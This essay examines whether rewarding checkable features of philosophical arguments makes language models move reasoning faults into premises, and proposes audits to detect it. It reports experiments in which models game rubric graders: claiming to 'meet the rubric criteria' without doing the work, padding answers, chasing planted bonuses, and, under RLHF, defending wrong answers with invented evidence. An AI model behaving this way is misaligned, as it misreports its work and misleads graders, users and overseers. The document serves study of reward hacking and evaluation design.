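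The analogy with employees is loose. A teacher has limited hours and usually cares about the pupils whatever the pay. A language model doesn't get tired, and its nearest equivalent to m is probably the habits it picked up from human writing, together with any other rewards in its training. Further training might weaken those habits. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) still applies the principal-agent model to AI, and argues that it suits the subject because the structure of the performance metric is unusually transparent. A developer can see exactly which components a rubric leaves out. But *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) points out that many such models assume the principal knows how the agent's effort affects what the principal observes, and a developer who had never thought of bridging premises would not know that.

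*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* suggests that it may sometimes be better not to reward an outcome, even an easily measured one, if other important outcomes can't be rewarded. In grading philosophy, this would mean giving validity little or no weight unless the grade also counts the plausibility of the premises. This is good advice if validity and plausibility are substitutes, but if they are complements, the developer would give up an improvement in both.

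### The argument for reduction

Supporters of checkable rewards can accept that some faults will move from the inferences to the premises and still expect less sophistry, mainly because a stated premise is easier to attack than a gap in the reasoning. Few readers of the lawgiver argument notice that "law" changes its meaning, but anyone can question a stated premise that regularities need an author.

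If an argument has passed the check and a reader still disbelieves its conclusion, they know the mistake is among the listed premises. If the check also covers quotations, they don't have to wonder whether the people cited said what is attributed to them. They know what the writer is asking them to accept, and can stop reading if they don't accept it.

Some kinds of sophistry would also become harder. An essay that relied on a misquotation, a contradiction or an ambiguous word would lose marks, and one too vague to test might too. *The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews a theory of everything by Christopher Langan, who presents it as built without unnecessary assumptions. The reviewer found the theory interesting in places but hard to understand and underspecified. In the comments, a reader with a doctorate in programming languages checked one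 section, on a "generative grammar", and concluded that it "isn't doing anything formal enough to have a mistake in it". Another commenter, who had spent more than 40 hours talking to Langan, replied that Langan does have a precise structure in mind, but that readers need to understand the background first. Although the two disagreed about the theory's value, they agreed that the next step should be to formalise a small part of it. That would be progress, but it wouldn't show that the theory is true.

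All this assumes that somebody examines the premises. During training, perhaps nobody does, because the score goes straight from the grader to the training procedure. Later readers may not either. They may miss one doubtful premise among twenty, and some may take a certificate of validity as a sign that the whole argument is good. A false generalisation can also be more persuasive than the gap in the reasoning it replaced. For example, a leap from "natural" to "purposeful" may look careless, but "Whatever is natural has a purpose" sounds like a principle.

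The two sides need to find out whether readers notice faulty premises more often than faulty inferences. Suppose 100 essays each contain one faulty inference, and readers notice half of them, leaving 50 unnoticed. Training then moves every fault into a premise. If readers notice 70% of the faulty premises, only 30 go unnoticed, so the reward has helped without removing any faults. If they notice only 30%, 70 go unnoticed.

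Training might also repair some faults instead of moving them. If readers notice only 30% of faulty premises, training would have to repair at least 29 of the 100 faults to avoid leaving readers worse off, since readers would miss 70% of the remaining 71, or about 50. The disagreement is therefore about how many faults training repairs and how good readers are at noticing a bad premise compared with a bad inference. Neglect would add a third quantity, the number of new faults.

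Readers' ability to find counterexamples to a premise probably varies by subject. They know plenty of cases involving promises or babies, but far fewer that would test a premise about the nature of time. The argument for reduction is therefore most convincing for essays about everyday ethics that hostile readers will study, and least convincing for abstract essays that nobody will check again.

### Rewarding plausibility as well

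One remedy is to score the premises and include that score in the reward, as most of the rules in the first table do. Rubric-based training already mixes easily verified criteria with others that need judgement, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that the two kinds complement each other. But if a judge scores plausibility, the model learns to write premises that the judge finds plausible, which may not be good ones.

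Commenters on *The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe* discussed this in another exchange. The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has written for years about decision theory and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how to do it), said that the review gave him a glimpse of a future in which people desperately try to evaluate complicated philosophical ideas from a superintelligent AI that might or might not be good at philosophy. Someone replied that luckily we can train AIs to give answers that sound plausible to humans. Wei Dai guessed that this was a joke, but in case anyone took it seriously, he answered that such training would make it even harder to find out whether the AI was competent.

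The other commenter asked how else he would train it and considered some alternatives, such as training a model to imitate human philosophers, which the commenter expected to fail without further optimisation. Another was to reward plausible answers only where humans are confident, and hope that the skill carries over to harder questions. A third was to reward answers that pass consistency checks, but the commenter thought this still amounts to rewarding "a particular notion of" plausibility. On this view, all training optimises for something like how good a judge thinks the answer is, but a developer might be able to avoid a large gap in ability between the model that writes and the judge.

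The claim about consistency checks seems only partly right. Once the judges agree on what two sentences mean, a derivation can show that they contradict each other, however plausible each sounds. But a writer rewarded for consistency will probably resolve the contradiction by dropping the sentence a judge would miss least.

Wei Dai replied that optimising directly for plausibility gives little assurance of reaching the truth, because people who start out confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. He gave analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy as examples. He would rather train the AI in some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be competent, and use plausibility only as a test for errors. Ideally, people would solve metaphilosophy first, so that they understood what they were training for.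 In *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with the research organisation Forethought, he discusses whether this is necessary before people can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

A developer could try to follow his advice by rewarding only the checkable components and keeping the premise score as a test. This would stop the model from learning to please the premise judge. But he also wants an independent reason to think the AI will be good at philosophy. Skill at producing valid arguments with accurate quotations isn't much of a reason, since X has both.

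The commenter also suggested training a model in an environment where good philosophy helps achieve something else, but had no idea what such an environment would look like. Wei Dai found this interesting. Such training would avoid the problem of judging premises, provided that success in the environment depended on those premises.

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, explains why such environments are hard to find. Forecasters can't test predictions about the distant future today, but they can practise on shorter-term ones. He says ethics never provides this kind of empirical feedback. We can observe which views philosophers come to agree on, but not whether those views are right. He suspects that parts of ethics may have no objectively correct method, and that people might go on disagreeing even after careful reflection. If so, a premise score partly measures how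 well an essay fits one group's way of doing philosophy, and the developer of the score has to choose the group.

Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He thinks people may be able to judge philosophical reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves, so a grader needn't be as good a philosopher as the model. He also suggests training on the best human examples, especially ones where someone has to apply a principle to a new case in practice.

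### Could better philosophy settle the premises?

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, proposes using this gap between judging and producing to train successive generations of AIs. Human philosophers would grade AIs and help to make them better philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and the process would continue for as long as each generation could recognise better philosophy than its own. The graders should reward skill in reasoning rather than agreement with their own views, although a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, is evidence of bad reasoning.

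The essay concedes that this might not work, because philosophies could be equally good "in some formal sense" and still reach different conclusions. The ideal Kantian would then be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, and more competent AIs might never converge. The two arguments about pigs raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

Bentham's Bulldog answers that people have substantive philosophical knowledge which formal competence can't explain. Philosophers know that the external world is real, although denying it involves no contradiction. They also plausibly know that logical positivism is false, although serious philosophers once believed it. Whatever gave people this knowledge could plausibly work for AIs too. People gained it without evolution selecting them for true beliefs about metaphysics, and developers can aim at philosophical competence directly. Just as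 enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution occurred, enough competence in philosophy may let an AI see which moral theory is true.

The external world is a good example, since most of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed accepted that it exists. But they were split over moral theory, where the comparison with biology helps less because biologists had fossils and experiments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

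Even if people do have this knowledge, grading may not pass it on to the model. Graders who stay neutral about substance would give two formally equal philosophies the same mark. They can use what they know only by marking some premises down as implausible, as a grader does with X's premise about agreements. The essay's exception for absurd conclusions lets in a little of this knowledge, but only for cases about as clear as the shape of the Earth. So if Bentham's Bulldog is right about what people know, that is a reason to include premise plausibility in the reward, and Wei Dai's warning then applies to whoever judges it.

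The essay also describes a plan by Carl Shulman that doesn't require anyone to judge philosophical premises. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason differently; one might give more weight to intuitions, another to simple theories. They would test which AI does best on questions with verifiable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers in philosophy. This plan rewards correct answers to checkable questions instead of the checkable parts of an argument, so an AI couldn't earn more reward by adding a bridging premise. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the best way to reason about verifiable questions may not be the best for unverifiable ones, and that getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. In that case, two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether it is wrong to kill pigs.

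## What training experiments show

Most training experiments relevant to displacement concern medicine, science and reading comprehension. One experiment trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas, but it rewarded arguments for their overall quality. No experiment seems to have rewarded only the checkable parts of philosophical writing.

A rising score isn't enough to show displacement, because the grader may be giving credit for things the answer doesn't contain. In that case the rewarded faults are where they were before, and the grader is missing them.

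### Wrong answers that convince people

People who mean to reward correct answers can end up rewarding persuasive ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using questions about a text and programming problems. The judges had only a few minutes for each answer. Training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, so they accepted more wrong answers. On the reading questions, the model sometimes defended a wrong answer with invented evidence or a consistent but false argument.

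The graders were trying to reward correct answers rather than consistent ones, but couldn't tell which answers were correct, so this result is grader error. Displacement would also produce consistent arguments from false premises. The result may still suggest which faults graders miss, because a hurried reader can spot a contradiction in the answer itself but has to go back to the text to catch an invented fact.

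More recent experiments mostly use models as graders. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses this setup to study debate as a remedy for reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the developer wanted.

### When the grader misapplies the rubric

The fullest study of such graders is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published in May 2026. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own weighted criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A grader model marked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the usual weighted average.

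In each subject, the researchers trained one model with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also assessed the answers but had no influence on training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on about 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong grader agreed with it on about 92% of both.

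Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

| Training run | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
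| Science, strong grader | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The panel's scores suggest that the share of wrong credits rose partly because the model had run out of real improvements to make. In the medicine run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's score kept rising. So the model improved at first, but its later gains in the weak grader's score came from the grader's mistakes. When the researchers repeated this run with models two and four times as large, the share of wrong credits rose by about the same amount.

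They also had a model sort the 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases the grader accepted part of what a criterion asked for, such as one item instead of two. In 35% it credited something missing from the answer, often by inferring it from context. In the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the right one, or just a mention of the topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

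A grader of philosophical essays could easily make the second kind of mistake. If a criterion requires the essay to state every premise its conclusion needs, a charitable grader may supply a missing premise without noticing and give the credit. A writer model trained on those grades could learn to leave premises out. This is the opposite of displacement, because the gap stays in the reasoning and the grader records a valid argument. A proof checker wouldn't make this mistake about a formal proof, but a model that translates the essay into logic could, as the study of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in Lean showed.

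The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all these models with human experts on a separate set of answers. On an F1 scale from 0 to 100, the panel's members and the strong grader scored between 79 and 81, while the weak grader scored about 75. Since the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits that the panel judged wrong may have been right. Panel errors are less likely to explain the rise under the weak grader.

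### When the rubric omits what matters

A grader can also apply the rubric correctly and still reward worse answers because the rubric leaves something out. To check for this, the researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with those from the untrained model. Frontier models judging by the rubric chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

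The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. These are the averages:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This result comes closest to displacement. Completeness, which the rubrics rewarded heavily, improved, and everything else got worse. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding something, such as false statements. The trained model met more of the inclusion criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers also became nearly three times as long.

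Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance is hard to avoid, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Similarly, a rubric for essays on Singer can list the objections a good essay should discuss, but nobody can anticipate every implausible premise a writer might use. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that a response can violate an essential criterion without losing reward if the rubric omits that criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes one remedy for reward hacking with rubrics.

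The researchers warn that they found only a correlation between meeting the inclusion criteria and writing longer answers with more false claims. They didn't run a direct test, which would train another model on rubrics that put more weight on avoiding errors. They also trained only once with each combination of subject and grader, so chance may have affected the results.

They found a weaker version of the pattern on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. They say this is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which put 22.5% of the weight on what a response should avoid. But they hadn't trained the model on those criteria, and the judges who gave the overall ratings didn't use them. The smaller fall must come from something else, perhaps the questions, so it isn't evidence that balanced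 rubrics would prevent the damage.

### Whether the judges without the rubric were right

Even the judges without the rubric were instructed to rate five qualities before giving an overall mark, and to pay special attention to factual correctness by counting specific false claims. They were supposed to give 5 for correctness to an answer with one or two minor errors, and 3 to an answer with three or four errors.

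This scale penalises long answers. Suppose the untrained model makes ten claims, one of them false, and the trained model makes thirty, three of them false. In both cases 10% of the claims are false, but the first model gets 5 and the second gets 3. Something like this may have happened during training, because as answers to a question met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed.

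So the trained model may have made more claims without becoming more careless about each one. How much this matters depends on how the answer uses its claims. A patient can skip a false item in a list of thirty symptoms, but when a philosophical argument needs all of its premises, each doubtful one makes the argument less likely to be sound.

The judges' preference for short answers isn't obviously wrong, since someone asking about a symptom may prefer a short answer to a thorough one. But no doctors or patients compared the two models' answers, and a different judge model or prompt might have produced another verdict. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) had two models compare answers from before and after rubric training, also without showing them a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the answers from before training. In science, one preferred those answers in about 1% of pairs and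 the other in about 90%, so agreement between such judges in one subject doesn't show that they are reliable in others.

### Missing criteria or too much adding up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers another explanation for the damage in medicine. It trained the model Qwen3-4B in the usual way, by adding up points for separate criteria. The model's score on detailed criteria for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that doctors had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and still failed both doctors' criteria for that case.

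According to the paper, the problem comes from adding up points. Reminding a patient to drink water can earn as many points as correctly deciding whether they need emergency care, and it is far easier. A model can therefore get the emergency decision wrong and make up the points with easy advice.

The researchers checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording could change it. An essay could gain points under a similar rubric by mentioning "the demandingness objection" to Singer without saying what it is.

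They then grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

Missing criteria may partly explain the other two thirds. The paper's full method also adds to each group a condition under which the answer fails, such as delaying urgent care. These conditions cover some things the original criteria left out. Even so, the model scored only 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, far below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model's answers were less complete.

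Grouping could make a validity reward harder to exploit. If an essay earned credit for an inference only when every premise of that inference was plausible, adding the bridging premise B4 would earn nothing unless the grader found B4 plausible. But grouping can't help if the rubric has no criterion for premises.

The damage from training on rubrics varied by task. The two judges preferred the trained model for dialogue and almost always preferred it for writing. Writing tasks resemble philosophical essays more than medical advice does, so the danger for philosophy may be smaller than the medical results suggest. But a judge who isn't checking premises may like a well-written essay with bad premises.

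### Credit for claiming to be correct

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a more blatant way for a model to earn credit. A model first learned to imitate a larger model's answers to scientific questions. The larger model could see the rubric and was told to maximise its score. The smaller model then trained by reinforcement learning, with another language model as the grader.

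In one task, the model had to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a constraint. The model wrote that its answer derived the distribution, was at least 7,000 words long and "meets the rubric criteria". The grader gave the answer full marks for claiming to provide a derivation. A model trained by a different method wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers as containing claims like these. The researchers had the same grader re-mark the flagged answers, telling it not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote text that met each criterion. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Most of the drop came from the re-marking, and checking the quotations lowered the score only slightly further.

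In another run, the larger model was not told to maximise its score, and the smaller model learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed things to discuss, including "a quantitative example", but didn't supply the example. The grader gave the outline 30 points out of 30.

Both are plain grader errors, because the rubric asked for a derivation or an explanation and a careful reader could see that there wasn't one. A philosophical essay might similarly contain the claim that its conclusion follows or that it represents Singer fairly. A proof checker would ignore the claim that the conclusion follows, and anyone could test the claim about Singer by looking up his article.

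Like the claim to have derived the formula, B4 asserts that an inference works instead of showing why. B4 is more troublesome because it does make the argument valid, so better grading of validity wouldn't catch it.

Whether a model finds a shortcut may also depend on how it is prepared before reinforcement learning. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues trained a second model with the same kind of rubric reward but prepared it differently. It wrote its own answers instead of copying finished ones, and learned from the probability the larger model assigned to each possible next word. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and marking them again lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

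The researchers suggest that the first model learned to claim success by copying answers that did, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit. If so, displacement will depend partly on a writer model's habits before anyone rewards it for validity. A model trained on essays full of bridging premises would be more likely to use them.

### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a grader's many biases a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias. They trained a small model on a normal rubric score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature: certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise for its own answer. Despite the title, they didn't repeat the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

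The researchers tested each of the four features on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and the other about health. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature to earn the bonus, and its normal score stopped rising or fell. In the other two, it never learned to do this, probably because it rarely produced the feature by accident. A reward for doing something therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do it within a given amount of training. This supports the doubt about premise 3 of the argument for displacement, the claim that a model learns the easiest available ways of raising its reward.

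The time it took also varied, from 68 steps for blessings in the health tasks to 478 for self-praise in the instruction tasks. Within each set of tasks, the model exploited a feature sooner if it had often appeared in good answers at the start of training. Xuekang Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with whatever made those answers good.

If that also holds for philosophical essays, bridging premises might spread quickly. Careful writers often state their assumptions, so a model rewarded for good arguments would learn to state premises anyway, and it might then add some that only fill a gap. However, six successful runs with one small model are weak evidence for this.

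Models that exploited the bonus sometimes still scored higher than before training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and ordinary rubric training raised this to 47.4. With a bonus for certain words, the trained model scored 44.4, still above the untrained model, but with a bonus for self-praise it scored only 36.1. A developer who finds reward hacking should therefore also check whether training improved the model overall.

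### Training on arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, by Marius De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports the experiment closest to philosophical writing. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature. In each dilemma a character has two duties, and a logic program confirmed that the character could fulfil either duty but not both. A small model, which served as its own judge, argued about each dilemma from the viewpoints of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

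The researchers then tested the model on other material:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story, even when the other person tells it | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts a user's questionable framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
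| Chooses the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more decisive, but its judgement didn't improve. Training hardly changed its tendency to agree with both sides of the same quarrel, which is a serious fault in a moral adviser. The fable results are weaker evidence, because someone can misread a fable and still have good moral judgement.

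The model also used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often, on its second pass through the dilemmas than on its first. Of the features that changed consistently, words like "must" were rewarded most. Word counts don't show whether the arguments got worse, but arguments that state more obligations and use "because" less often may sound more convincing without giving better reasons.

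Four worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model even more consistent than training did. It changed its verdict in only 2.1% of the reordered dilemmas and sided with the storyteller less often, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. This kind of consistency, like validity, is therefore easy to achieve, and a model can gain it while getting worse at something else.

The reward was for the quality of the whole argument, not for its checkable parts, so none of this is displacement in the strict sense. It isn't clearly grader error either. When the judge preferred the same argument whichever order the two appeared in, its choice usually matched people's, as often after training as before. But training raised the share of pairs in which the judge had no stable preference from about a third to nearly half.

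*ArgGYM* comes closer to rewarding only the checkable parts, because a program marks the model's answers about small symbolic debates. Training raised the share of tasks the model completed from 20.4% to 53.3%. The model also improved on kinds of problem it hadn't trained on, so rewarding formal correctness can produce real formal skill.

The largest gains were on tasks where the model had to change the debate, for example by adding something that defeats a claim. The program accepted any permitted change that had the required effect. One task forbids adding strict rules, which have no exceptions, while a matching task allows them. A strict rule from the existing premises to the desired conclusion would work much like B4. But the premises are only symbols, so they can't be plausible or implausible, and the experiment can't show whether a model would choose less plausible ones in a philosophical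 essay.

### Which findings fit displacement

The table sorts the findings by which explanation fits them best.

| Finding | What the reward was for | What went wrong | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, strong grader, medicine | Mostly including the right content | More false claims, padding and irrelevance | Displacement, with doubts |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | A sum of many criteria | Easy advice made up for missing the main decision | Partly displacement |
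| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak grader | The same as with the strong grader | The grader credited content that was missing or wrong | Grader error |
| Xinpeng Wang and colleagues | Scientific content | The grader accepted claims of success | Grader error |
| Xuekang Wang and colleagues | Rubric score plus a planted bonus | The model chased the bonus | Grader error, by design |
| Wen and colleagues | Human approval | People believed wrong answers | Grader error |
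| *Consistency Is Not Validity* | Overall quality of argument | Judgement didn't improve with consistency | Neither |
| *ArgGYM* | Formal correctness | Nothing that the experiment could detect | Neither |

The second finding fits only partly, because the rubric's criteria often included the main decision. The rubric rewarded it too little, and the model neglected it.

Even the first finding differs from what critics of checkable rewards predict for philosophy. The medical model seems to have added new faults by writing more, as a writer who neglected the premises would. None of these experiments looked for gaps in an argument that had been relabelled as premises. Such gaps would be hard to find in medical answers, which mostly give facts and advice instead of deriving a conclusion from premises.

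## Testing whether faults have moved, and countering it

A developer who rewards validity will see validity scores rise, but can't tell from those scores whether the faults have disappeared or moved into the premises. To find out, someone has to check the whole argument, including the parts that aren't rewarded.

### Auditing a grading scheme

The auditors choose 100 contested questions that don't appear in the training data. They ask the writer model for an argument about each question before training and again afterwards, with the same prompt and word limit. They then shuffle the 200 arguments and give them to philosophers who don't know which version wrote which argument. The philosophers mark every fault and record whether it is in an inference, an attribution or a premise. The auditors compare the total number of faults before and after training, and the number of each type.

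Machine translation evaluators already work this way. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) describes a standard scheme in which annotators mark the exact words that contain an error, then give its category and severity. In one variant, they see two translations of the same passage side by side. Philosophers could compare two arguments about the same question this way, though the contrast might reveal which came from the trained model.

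It is hard to keep the philosophers from guessing which version wrote each argument. The raters in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* couldn't see who had written a critique, but could often tell when it was a language model. Training may also give a model's writing recognisable features, such as explicit statements of its assumptions. The auditors can ask the philosophers for their guesses at the end, and trust the results less if the guesses are accurate.

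The philosophers must mark a gap as a gap, however obvious the missing premise is. If one of them charitably supplied the premise and then marked it as implausible, the same fault would count as a premise fault both before training, when the model left the premise out, and after training, when the model wrote it in. The audit would then fail to show that the fault had moved.

Here are some invented results for the 100 arguments from each version, leaving out attribution faults for simplicity:

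| Result | Inference faults | Premise faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| After: displacement | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| After: reduction | 5 | 22 | 27 |
| After: some of each | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| After: displacement and new faults | 5 | 70 | 75 |

Inference faults fall by 35 in every case, so a developer who checked only validity would think all four results equally good. With 55 premise faults, the total is unchanged, so the reward has only moved faults from the inferences to the premises. With 22, nearly all of the 35 faults have been eliminated. With 40, premise faults have risen by 20, so the total has fallen by 15.

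Totals can't show that a particular gap became a particular premise. The model might have repaired 35 gaps and, by neglecting its premises, introduced 35 unrelated faults in them. Comparing the old and new arguments on each question helps to distinguish the two cases. If the old argument leapt from "natural" to "purposeful" and the new one contains the premise that whatever is natural has a purpose, the model has turned the gap into a premise.

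### Chance, other causes and missed faults

Criminologists have a similar problem when police concentrate on one area and crime may move to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a measure of this called the weighted displacement quotient. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a related formula for the total net effect of a project:

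total net effect = [R_b(C_a/C_b) − R_a] + [D_b(C_a/C_b) − D_a]

R is the number of crimes in the area the police targeted, D is the number in the area crime might move to, and C is the number in a control area. b and a stand for before and after. In an audit, R would be the number of inference faults, D the number of premise faults, and C the total number of faults from a control model trained the same way but without the validity reward.

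Suppose the control model's faults fell from 60 to 48, so C_a/C_b is 0.8. The net effect in the displacement case is (32 − 5) + (16 − 55) = −12, so the validity reward left the model with 12 more faults than it would otherwise have had. In the reduction case the net effect is 21, not 33, because 12 faults would have disappeared anyway. The formula assumes that inference and premise faults would have fallen at the same rate without the reward. Auditors who doubt that can use a separate ratio for each type of fault.

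Fault totals also vary by chance. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, couldn't calculate confidence intervals for the weighted displacement quotient, so he devised a simpler statistic that has them. We can roughly estimate the uncertainty in the audit by treating the faults as independent random events. The standard error of the difference between two totals is then the square root of their sum. For 60 and 60 that is about 11, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21 either side of zero. An unchanged total is therefore compatible with a real fall of about a third, or a rise of the same size. The fall from 60 to 27 is too large to attribute to chance. The auditors would need about four times as many arguments to halve the relative uncertainty.

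The philosophers will also miss some faults, perhaps more in premises than in inferences. Suppose they catch 90% of faulty inferences but only 60% of faulty premises. If training moved faults into the premises without removing any, the philosophers would still find fewer, about 48 instead of 60.

Auditors can estimate these rates by planting faults themselves. Xuekang Wang and colleagues similarly added known biases to a grader to test whether an automatic monitor could tell from training records when a model began to exploit a bias. They dated the start of exploitation to when both the gap between the rewarded score and the score without the bias was widening and the share of high-scoring answers that exploited the bias was growing. A developer worried about displacement could regularly check how many of the highest-scoring essays contain bridging premises, instead of waiting for the final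 audit.

### Faults of unequal weight

Counting faults gives a careless step in an aside the same weight as a false premise that the whole argument needs. Translation evaluators address this by weighting errors by severity. *LQM* (2026), which extends the standard scheme, gives a minor error 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. A fault in an argument might count as critical if it must be repaired for the conclusion to have any support.

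The choice of weights can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose the 60 faults before training are 46 minor and 14 major, with a total weight of 116, and the 27 faults after training are 15 minor, 8 major and 4 critical, with a total weight of 155. The arguments score worse after training, even though the number of faults has more than halved. If a critical fault weighed 10 instead of 25, the total after training would be 95 and the arguments would score better. The auditors should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results, and report whether other reasonable weights would change the verdict.

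A gap in an argument and the premise that bridges it should count as equally serious faults, since stating the premise gives the reader no more reason to believe the conclusion. If philosophers tended to mark the gap as major and the premise as minor, replacing the gap with the premise would look like an improvement.

*LQM* also divides the total weight by the number of words. That makes sense for translations, because a longer text has more room for errors. But one critical fault in a 500-word argument would give a score of 95 out of 100, and padding the argument to 1,000 words would raise the score to 97.5. Auditors of arguments should count faults per argument instead.

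### Premise faults that raters dispute

Raters will disagree about many premise faults. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, asked five people, including three philosophy graduate students, whether 60 counterexamples refuted their target definitions. Agreement between pairs of raters was low, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.38. One definition of accusing was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again." Three raters thought this refuted the definition. A fourth thought the mother was accusing her child, as the definition implies, and the fifth found the definition ambiguous.

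Ignoring disputed faults would be a serious mistake in an audit for displacement, because they are concentrated in the premises. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) does something similar with translation ratings, whose lowest level is for "negligible or arguable" errors. It leaves that level out when converting the ratings to the standard scheme. Suppose the raters agree on all the inference faults, on 12 of the 20 premise faults before training, and on 20 of the 55 afterwards. The number of agreed faults then falls from 52 to 25, which looks like a large reduction, but the number of faults marked by at least one rater stays at 60.

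The auditors should report both totals. If the totals support different answers, the audit hasn't settled the matter. It also helps to choose raters on both sides of each question, because a rater who accepts an argument's conclusion is unlikely to mark a premise as faulty just to avoid that conclusion.

### Asking for both sides

A second test doesn't require philosophers to mark faults. The developer picks a contested claim, asks the writer model for the best argument for it and the best argument for its denial, and grades both. If both arguments get full marks, the scores are not evidence of which side is true.

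If the model can earn full marks for 90% of true claims and also for 90% of false ones, learning that an argument got full marks should leave a reader exactly as confident in its conclusion as before. If the rate for false claims were 60%, a reader who began 50% confident could become 60% confident. Nobody can measure these rates on contested claims, but developers can test the model on claims that nearly everyone regards as settled, such as that other people have minds. If arguments against those claims also get full marks, the grading isn't detecting bad premises even in easy cases.

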